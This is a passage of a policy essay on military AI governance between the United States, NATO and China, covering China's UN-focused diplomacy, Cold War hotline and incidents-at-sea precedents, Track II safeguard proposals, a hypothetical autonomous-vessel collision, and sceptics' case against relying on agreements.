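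All of this is a much stronger argument against a bloc that imposes its rules than against one that proposes them. China has also proposed rules with small groups of partners. In 2011 it submitted a code of conduct for information security to the UN with Russia and a few other states, and in 2015 all the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping whose leading powers are China and Russia, submitted a new version. In the white paper, the Chinese government even claims that the UN's framework for state behaviour in cyberspace, which includes the 11 voluntary norms, grew out of this code. That is generous to China, because Western governments also had a large part in the negotiation. But if the government believes it, it accepts that a few like-minded states can write a first draft, provided that all the others can amend it at the UN.

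NATO's members could therefore test whether China's procedural objection is sincere by taking the six principles to the General Assembly and letting other countries change them. The allies would lose control of the wording, but China could no longer object to the procedure and would have to say which of the principles it dislikes.

China also works on AI governance outside the UN. The World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai on China's initiative. Fu told the Security Council that it was the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, described it as an open platform and invited more countries to join. The Political Declaration was also open to new endorsers.

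### What Chinese officers and scholars write about AI in war

The Chinese military calls modernising its forces around AI "intelligentization". Officers and defence scholars write a lot about it, mostly for one another, and in a different tone from the diplomats.

Chinese analysts' favourite phrase is "overtaking on the curve", which means passing a faster car at a bend. According to Yuan, many of them think AI offers China such a chance. The United States is ahead in most older kinds of military power, so a change in what wins wars gives China an opening that building more of the same weapons would not. Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap quickly. China's armed forces have tied the effort to their centenary in 2027 and a broader modernisation deadline in 2035.

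These writers expect AI to help mostly with speed. They use an American model, the OODA loop, which breaks combat into four repeated steps (observe, orient, decide, act). Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the enemy has understood the last move. AI could shorten every step by processing more sensor data, giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield, predicting what the opponent will do and suggesting responses. They also want AI for war games, which matter more to them than they might to Americans because the Chinese armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979 and have little recent combat data of their own.

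In much of the same literature, Chinese analysts warn that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a nuclear crisis, that enemies could poison the data a model learns from, and that neither side can predict what the other's opaque systems will recommend. Yuan found that the analysts' trust in AI for nuclear command remains fairly low and that they want people to stay at the centre of it.

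Chinese scholars disagree about how much AI threatens nuclear stability. In 2019 Luo Yi warned in the magazine World Affairs that AI might increase the risk of nuclear war. In 2025 Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao examined how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States. Others hold what Yuan describes as the general view, and are confident that stability will last because nuclear powers can hide, harden and duplicate their forces. Lawyers have also written about military AI, including Zhang Weihua, who in 2025 discussed decision-support systems and humanitarian law, a subject Western lawyers were debating at the same time. However, much of this work is about American and Russian systems. Yuan found little public information on how far China has brought AI into its own nuclear forces, so it is hard to tell whether these concerns have influenced what China builds.

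They seem to have influenced its diplomacy. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reads the white paper as a move towards a more active role in arms control, and attributes the move to growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the line between one kind of warfare and another. For instance, an AI-guided strike on a conventional command post might also disable a nuclear one. If Jiang is right, the request to give up absolute advantage reflects a real fear and is not only a debating point against Washington.

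This position is still hard to reconcile with the hope of "overtaking on the curve". Articles in military journals are not orders, and American officers write just as enthusiastically about getting ahead. A Chinese diplomat could also point out that overtaking someone is different from gaining an absolute advantage over them. But the same tension appears in a single sentence of the white paper, where the government pledges that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and then says it is modernising its forces in line with, among other things, "global military revolution trends". Keeping pace with other armed forces is a large part of what most people mean by an arms race.

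There is a similar problem with speed. The officers want AI to shorten the time between seeing a target and acting on it, while the diplomats want a human to keep the final decision. An army can have both up to a point, but beyond that the person deciding either slows the system down or approves whatever it recommends. Neither the Chinese papers nor NATO's give guidance on which to prefer.

### Delay or conviction

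Critics suspect that China's real aim is to buy time. Yuan calls Beijing's stance ambivalent because it explores military uses of AI while declining to be bound by the REAIM declarations. Yuan also reports that analysts think Beijing wants maximum flexibility in competing with the United States. Within weeks of the 2021 paper, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and complained that the first thing anyone wants to know is whether China intends to build autonomous weapons.

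Insisting on the UN could delay an agreement, because universal rules with broad consensus need the support of nearly every government, including those that don't want any rules. While the talks go on, China can work towards its targets for 2027 and 2035 and blame others for the lack of progress. Jin's remark about needing room to develop fits this account well, although Jin is a journalist, not a negotiator.

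Beijing's defenders can reply that it has held the same position since 2021, before the Political Declaration, the first REAIM summit and Stoltenberg's offer, so China cannot have invented it to avoid any of them. China (2022) opened a working paper on autonomous weapons with a section on military AI and reused a sentence from the year before word for word. China set out its principles under eight headings in 2021 and five in April 2025. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, grouped them into three pairs that October, and Sun had four a year later. But all these versions include prudence, human control and broad consultation.

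The spokesman for China's armed forces has also publicly stated the diplomats' position. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesman, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang answered that relevant weapons must stay under human control and criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The question gave him a convenient opportunity to criticise Washington, but his statement would still make it a little more embarrassing for China to field a weapon that plainly broke the rule.

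The record shows that China did not make up its position to suit the moment. That doesn't rebut the charge of delay, because a government can hold a position for years when it requires little of that government. A better test is whether China has become more specific as the talks have gone on, and the evidence on this favours the critics. The 2021 paper's most easily verified demand, that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time, does not appear in the white paper's section on military AI. China has also still not specified what belongs in each of its tiers. Yuan credits Beijing with promoting agreements not to use AI weapons against each other's strategic assets, which would be a real limit, but the position paper Yuan cites contains no such proposal.

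China has also drafted rules in other fields when it wanted them. With Russia, it submitted a draft treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The government's white paper describes that treaty and the code for cyberspace at some length, but lists no comparable draft for military AI. Arguably, those drafts were tactical too, since the United States was never likely to accept the space treaty. Beijing is probably sincere about its general principles but in no hurry to turn them into obligations. The same was true of NATO's governments in 2021, but they did at least set up a board to write a standard, although they haven't published one.

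Cooperation with Russia makes the UN route even slower. The two governments, which also coordinate on space and cyberspace, held consultations on military AI in Beijing in early 2024. But China asks the UN to take the lead on military AI, while Russia joined the United States in opposing resolutions on it in 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). One of these resolutions, on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over Russian objections, but the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so Russia alone can block the universal rules that China says it wants.

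## The case for starting with warnings, hotlines and other confidence-building measures

A UN agreement on military AI could take years or never come, and both NATO and China are already putting AI into their forces. Some researchers and officials therefore want the two sides to start with confidence-building measures, which reduce accidents and misunderstandings, and leave limits on weapons for later. Two governments can agree to call each other when a drone malfunctions without first agreeing on what counts as responsible military AI. These measures mostly don't require inspectors, because neither side has promised to give up a weapon.

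Proponents of these measures worry about accidents that look like attacks. Armed forces had such accidents long before AI, but AI makes them harder to explain. When a crewed ship hits another one, its captain can apologise by radio, and its navy can ask the captain what happened. An autonomous vessel has nobody aboard to ask, and its owners may need days to work out why it changed course. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a similar worry about computer networks. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

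Supporters of this approach mostly cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several confidence-building measures while building thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Three Cold War measures

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. Nikita Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and it was running by the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and text gave the other time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they were likely to notice any fault before a crisis.

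The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria. Johnson's message had cleared up one possible misunderstanding, but the hotline couldn't remove a real conflict of interest.

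The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each also had to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each had to give advance notice of any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

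There is less evidence that this agreement worked. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because exercise data had got into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. Neither side appears to have told the other about its false alarm while it lasted, though Leonid Brezhnev later complained to President Carter about the first one. Their silence isn't very surprising, since the agreement relied on officers telling a rival about a fault in their most secret systems just when they suspected that rival of attacking. An AI incident channel would rely on much the same thing.

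The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 has the best reputation of the three. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The agreement required captains to obey the ordinary regulations for preventing collisions, which it called the "Rules of the Road". Stoltenberg used the same phrase 51 years later. Captains also had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring near each other, and could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships. The two governments gave notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers from both sides met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

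Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement with making serious incidents less common. The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Relations were also improving in 1972, so the agreement was probably not the only cause of the decline. It also did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement helped restrain reckless captains, but the governments still disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there. Much of the friction between American and Chinese ships in the South China Sea is about the same kind of question.

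### The same ideas applied to AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz, who later joined the Pentagon, and Paul Scharre, an analyst at the think tank CNAS, adapted Cold War confidence-building measures to military AI. Among other measures, they proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Rivals would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' craft.

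An agreement covering uncrewed vessels would need more detail than the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the final text left captains to judge what was safe. An experienced officer can usually guess what another officer will do at 500 metres, but nobody can tell from outside how an uncrewed vessel will behave after a software update. The new agreement would therefore probably have to set a minimum distance in metres and specify what the vessel does when someone blocks its way.

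Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous craft with a light of an agreed colour or a radio signal, so that a nearby captain would know that nobody aboard can answer a call and that a strange manoeuvre may not be a threat. However, the captain would have to trust that the mark was accurate. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, notes in a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that outsiders can hardly distinguish a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. A navy could switch the light off to hide what its boats can do, or switch it on to make a deliberate ramming look like a software fault. The same boat might also switch from remote control to autonomous operation when it loses its radio link.

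Another proposal is to close some areas to autonomous craft, such as a crowded strait or the waters around a disputed island. This would reduce dangerous encounters more directly than any signal could. But it is also a modest form of arms control, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a map of waters whose ownership they dispute.

Notification seems easier. A hundred drones taking off together look much the same in an attack or an exercise, and a short notice the week before would remove most of the doubt. Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what they learned about safety. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the same expert dialogue, would go further and ask for advance notice of deployments and reports after operations. Advance notice reveals a time and a place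 but not how the software works. But an attacker can also announce an exercise, as Russia did while gathering troops around Ukraine before its invasion in February 2022.

Governments have reason to discuss testing with a rival because the rival's badly tested drone is dangerous to everyone near it. Horowitz and Scharre wanted governments to be more open about how they test military AI, and Kahl proposes that the two sides exchange their testing principles and ways of documenting tests, but "not code". But better testing also gives the rival a better weapon. Washington accepted a similar trade-off in December 1962, when the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the American effort to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly to encourage Moscow to do the same. American officials thought it was better for the United States if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't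 fire a missile.

Sharing warhead locks with a rival is easier than sharing most AI safety measures, because a lock doesn't make the warhead more accurate. But tests that help developers stop a targeting program from confusing ambulances with troop carriers also help them make it better at finding troop carriers. So governments would probably start by sharing tests of how a vessel avoids collisions or shuts itself down.

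### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Several of these proposals come from a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run it since October 2019. Participants in Track II talks are not officials, though many used to be, and they hope to inform governments. They can raise ideas that a diplomat would need permission to mention, and either government is free to ignore them.

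Melanie Sisson of Brookings described for the group the kind of crisis it was trying to prevent. She divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis begins with a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a dangerous way. The other side sees what the system does and the damage it causes, but has to choose its response without knowing whether a failure or a decision started the crisis.

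Sisson admits that nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely such crises are, so the two countries can't just start with the largest risk. They could count the scenarios they can foresee for each kind of system, or begin with the systems closest to deployment. Sun prefers to focus on systems that are nearly ready while watching for others that are ready sooner than expected. Either way, an agreement about autonomous boats would probably come before one about more exotic systems, because navies already have the boats.

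Kahl's list also includes measures that would make a hotline more useful. The two sides would agree on a classification of failures and incidents, so that duty officers knew which ones to report, and on a standard procedure for reporting them. They would also promise not to use AI to imitate each other's officials, and agree on ways to check that a text or voice message is genuine. Johnson and Kosygin had less reason to worry about fakes, but a convincing fake call from an admiral could now start a war through the hotline itself.

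The American and Chinese contributors want somewhat different things. Kahl doubts that verifiable agreements on deploying military AI are achievable soon, and looks for steps neither side would regret. Sun wants both countries to agree that some military uses are off limits, and sees confidence-building as support for international legal instruments, with the UN as one place to develop them. Their governments differ in a similar way, but both men start with practical steps the two countries could take together.

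Participants in this dialogue also proposed the "nuclear-style safeguards" that made headlines in September 2026. Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published them in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), as an American and a Chinese perspective. According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and for a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

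The hotline is a confidence-building measure, but most of the experts' safeguards are not. A ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, for example, is a limit. Because the word "safeguards" covers both, a government could accept the hotline, leave out the limits, which are harder to accept, and still announce that it had adopted the experts' safeguards.

The governments took up roughly this part of the proposals. The experts published in the second week of September, American officials proposed an alert system on 20 September, and the two leaders agreed to one within days. It is unclear how much the experts influenced that agreement. AsiaOne reports that the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, but that neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals. The agreed system also differs from the military hotline Jiang wanted.

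### The official channel of 2026

The American proposal came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Bessent comparing AI to "any cross-border activity" in which more transparency would help. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That probably made it easier to agree on, since the two countries could discuss accidents without reopening their largest technology dispute.

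At the end of Xi's visit, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Their announcements were nearly the same, but the White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026 and the Chinese government wrote "in" November, according to the texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

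The two governments also used different names for the subject. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese announcement uses "AI". The difference doesn't matter if the terms mean the same thing, but if American officials come to read "super intelligence" as only the most advanced models, the dialogue may not cover the navigation software on a patrol boat.

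Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and channel among the eight outcomes. It separately reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The governments have therefore publicly promised both an AI channel and a military crisis agreement, but have not said that the channel will involve the armed forces or that the agreement will cover AI.

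The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first round took place under their economic and trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up would continue there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government seems to have explained why, but the most likely reason is convenience. Bessent and He were already leading the trade talks, which had reached their eighth round, so they had staff, a schedule and some experience reaching agreements. Washington also has no single office for AI arms control, according to AsiaOne. Beijing has an obvious one in the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, but that department needed an American counterpart, and the US official offering to talk was the Treasury secretary.

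An AI channel run by trade officials, who are already busy, is more likely to stay in use than one run by a neglected committee. However, trade officials don't command ships, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks as well. The Incidents at Sea agreement survived several bad years in US-Soviet relations partly because naval officers ran it themselves, with little publicity.

On 10 November Bessent said the Americans expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Part of Kahl's proposal is therefore on the official agenda, at least on the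 American side and for advanced models in general. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that China's public summary did not mention these subjects and that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments had still not announced a date for it. At the meeting, Xi called for closer contact to prevent AI risks, according to Xinhua. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which does not mention a separate session or a working channel.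 Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a separate session or an operating channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### An autonomous vessel rams a frigate

The nearest real precedent was fairly mild. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, close to the American ship operating it. The American crew radioed for its return without success, and China gave it back five days later. Nobody was hurt, and people on both sides could see what was happening.

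Suppose instead that an American autonomous patrol vessel is following a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea at night, with two more patrol vessels of the same kind a few miles behind. Spray on a camera causes the lead vessel's software to miscalculate the frigate's turn. At 2:10 a.m., the vessel hits the frigate near the stern and kills two sailors.

Suppose the two sides have no channel. The frigate's captain sees a military vessel turn towards the ship and hit it, and radio calls get no answer. The captain can't tell whether the cause is a fault, an order from Washington or a hacker. Two more vessels are approaching on the same course, and at 2:14 the captain fires on them and sinks one. The American operators, in a control room hundreds of miles away, lost the picture from the first vessel at 2:10 and now see the second disappear. To them it looks as if China has attacked two of their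 boats. Both crews accurately report what they saw up the chain of command. By the time diplomats reach each other in the morning, Beijing and Washington have each publicly accused the other of attacking, and neither can accept that it was an accident without backing down in public.

A hotline between capitals would change nothing before 2:14, because no message could travel from the control room through Washington and Beijing to the frigate in four minutes. A measure agreed beforehand and usable on the spot could help the captain. If the vessel carried a mark identifying it as autonomous, the captain would know why nobody answered. If the two navies had agreed that autonomous vessels stop after any collision, the captain could watch whether the other two vessels stopped. A shared radio frequency for reaching the operators would be better still.

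The hotline matters for the decisions that come next. At 2:25 Washington doesn't yet know why the vessel turned, but it can tell Beijing in a short message that one of its vessels has hit a Chinese ship, that nobody ordered this, that it has halted all similar vessels in the area, and that it will write again within the hour. Officials in Beijing can check part of that message immediately, because Chinese radar shows whether the vessels have halted. They can hold back their announcement and wait for the next message before choosing a response.

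Some invented numbers show why the part that Beijing can check matters so much. Suppose officials there initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60%. They think the Americans would report a real accident 95% of the time and falsely claim an accident after half of all deliberate attacks. The message then lowers their estimate only to about 44%, because an attacker might send it too. But suppose they think the Americans would both send the message and halt their other vessels after 95% of accidents and only 10% of deliberate attacks. The message and the halt together would then lower the estimate from 60% to about 14%.

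On the same numbers, having a channel also carries a risk. If a channel exists but no message comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate rises to about 94%. The Americans may be silent only because their lawyers are still arguing about the wording, but Beijing could read the silence as guilt. A channel therefore needs a rule that the first message is sent quickly, even if it contains almost no information, and the people who use it need practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking", which the teleprinter operators of 1963 got from hourly tests.

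The channel announced in September might not carry this message, because a collision at sea may not count as an "SI incident" and the people on the line may work for the Treasury. The planned memorandum between the two militaries seems better suited to it, if it includes uncrewed vessels. But the memorandum would cover only two navies, so the other 31 members of NATO would have no such line to Beijing if one of their drones hit the frigate.

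### The objection that these measures limit nothing

A hotline leaves both sides free to build whatever they like. Lonergan, who thinks the American–Chinese measures may be useful, says that they would not restrain innovation, change the balance of AI power or include any means of enforcement. Trump agreed to the alert system in September while saying that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A president with that priority can clearly accept such a measure without giving up much.

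Defenders of these measures can answer that no proposed treaty would ban the weapon that endangered the frigate in the scenario. The uncrewed vessel was following the frigate legally and hit it by mistake. A limit on autonomous weapons might reduce the number that can fire without human approval, but navies would still have uncrewed boats that could collide with other ships. Reducing such accidents is worthwhile even if arsenals never shrink.

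A more worrying version of the objection is that warnings could make limits less likely. Governments that can point to a hotline face less pressure to negotiate anything harder, and some states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons already worry about this. A navy might also send its drones closer to a rival's ships if it believes a phone call can resolve any collision. Similarly, Chinese officials have long complained that rules for close encounters make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, when Beijing would prefer them to stay away.

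During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow worked on warnings and limits at the same time. They signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The 1971 agreement on accidents came out of the same talks that produced the first limits on strategic weapons, which the two governments signed on 26 May 1972, one day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. This history doesn't support the idea that warnings displace limits, and progress on one may have helped the other. But it doesn't quite support doing warnings first either. Following it more closely would mean running Bessent's channel alongside talks on limits, such as Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. There is no public sign of such talks.

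Still, a hotline is probably better than nothing. It costs little, and its main risks, such as one side misreading the other's silence or receiving a forged message, have fairly simple remedies. The larger concern is that Beijing might not answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

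## The case against relying on agreements with China

Sceptics regard that declined call as typical. They expect China's leaders to keep a promise about military AI only as long as it suits them, and they think the United States and its allies should plan for the day when it no longer does. Most do not object to talks, but they oppose making anyone's safety depend on the results.

### A lead instead of a promise

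In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Chinese and Russian commitments to be empty. Congress had created the commission, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House committee on China, argued more broadly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should try to win its competition with China, and that the Biden administration had settled for managing it.

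Scott Bessent, the official in charge of the AI talks, is also the most powerful sceptic. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, American officials proposed the AI alert system to Beijing.

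An arms agreement is least reliable in a crisis, when the other government has the most to gain from breaking it. A lead in military AI is useful even if the other government has been cheating for years, because the side with better AI can find vulnerabilities in its own networks before its rival does, track the rival's drones and plan faster.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. If he is right, a government that gave up its lead to get an agreement would lose the leverage it needs to get another.

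The argument is strong against limits that slow the leader down, but fairly weak against warnings and hotlines. Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States is 12 months ahead in targeting software and both countries agree to field nothing new for six months. The gap stays at 12 months if both comply, but falls to six if only the United States does. An agreement to warn each other about drone exercises would not delay the United States, so if China broke it, the United States would be about where it started. The commission seems to have recognized this difference, because it dismissed Chinese promises on autonomous weapons but recommended in the same report talking to Beijing about how AI affects crises.

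A lead in military AI has weaknesses too. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the Cuban missile crisis was the most dangerous two weeks of the Cold War. Some historians think the American advantage helped persuade Khrushchev to back down, but it also helps explain why he put missiles in Cuba. A lead also doesn't prevent accidents. An autonomous American patrol vessel that misjudges a Chinese frigate's turn could hit it no matter which country has the better models, and a country that feels it is behind may field its own vessels before they are ready.

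A rival can also copy a technological lead. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. If Chinese engineers can partly reproduce the American advantage by querying American products, it may not last as long as its defenders hope.

### Open societies and the uses of delay

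Even an agreement that required equal sacrifices from both countries might not bind them equally, because Americans would find it harder to cheat in secret. In 2018 thousands of Google employees publicly protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to today's Maven system, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with American AI companies over the terms for using their models was in the newspapers within weeks. A Chinese engineer who tried to start a similar dispute could go to prison.

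Sceptics often cite the precedent of the treaty banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

China is less opaque than this comparison implies. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives on the Chinese military's use of commercial AI, which drew much of its evidence from China's own procurement records. The military had sought servers that could run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and it wanted AI for "intelligent attack" in cyber exercises and for writing medical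 records. The committees also found that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, but did not find out what they discussed there. Outsiders can therefore learn quite a lot about what the Chinese armed forces buy, but it would be much harder for them to learn whether an officer approved each attack, which is what most proposed rules are about.

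The sceptics' remaining worry is that China would use talks to gain time or information. The worry about time is weaker, because delay helps the country that is behind only if the country ahead stops while the talks go on, and neither the United States nor China has paused anything for them. The worry about information is more reasonable. If two delegations compare how they test advanced models, each will learn which failures the other is looking for and can guess which ones the other has missed. But American officials learn from such meetings too, and Chinese officials can read more about the American armed forces than American officials know about the Chinese ones.

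### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips before the talks had produced anything. American law already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on those chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to stop this. Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and suppliers face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

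According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Commerce Department. The Treasury was therefore drafting a new restriction on China's access to AI while its secretary, Bessent, was preparing to discuss AI safety with China.

Beijing responded the next day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry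 identified the commitment that Washington had supposedly broken, and the American proposal for an AI channel had left out chip controls. The charge of bad faith is therefore hard to support, though the complaint about timing is easier to understand because the leaders were due to meet two days later.

Chip controls appeal to sceptics because Washington can refuse an export licence whether or not Beijing keeps its word. But the controls make agreements harder to reach. If a Chinese military laboratory found that its targeting software failed in fog, telling the Americans would give useful information to a government that is trying to slow Chinese AI down. And if the controls will stay whatever China does, they give China no reason to behave well. In 1992 Washington got a Chinese promise on missile exports by lifting sanctions, and it could in principle trade chips for limits on military AI,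 but it might not get much in return. After the summit, Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne. But he thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Turkey's Anadolu Ajansı quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, whereas "globalist" would cover only rules written internationally. Either position rules out China's preferred outcome,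 a universal agreement at the UN.

*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that China's account of the meeting between Trump and Xi describes no specific safety mechanism. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still unresolved after the meeting and that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

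Bessent saw no conflict between the rivalry and the leaders' agreement that a human should be involved in any major military operation. Asked about it on his return, he said that competition had nothing to do with it, AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He was talking about models that attackers use to break into computers, although people quote him as if he meant security in general. His claim is plausible for hacking, because whoever has the better model can find and repair a weakness before the other side exploits it. It is much less plausible for cheap weapons. A better American language model would not have stopped the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose guidance module cost a few hundred dollars.

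### What China is building

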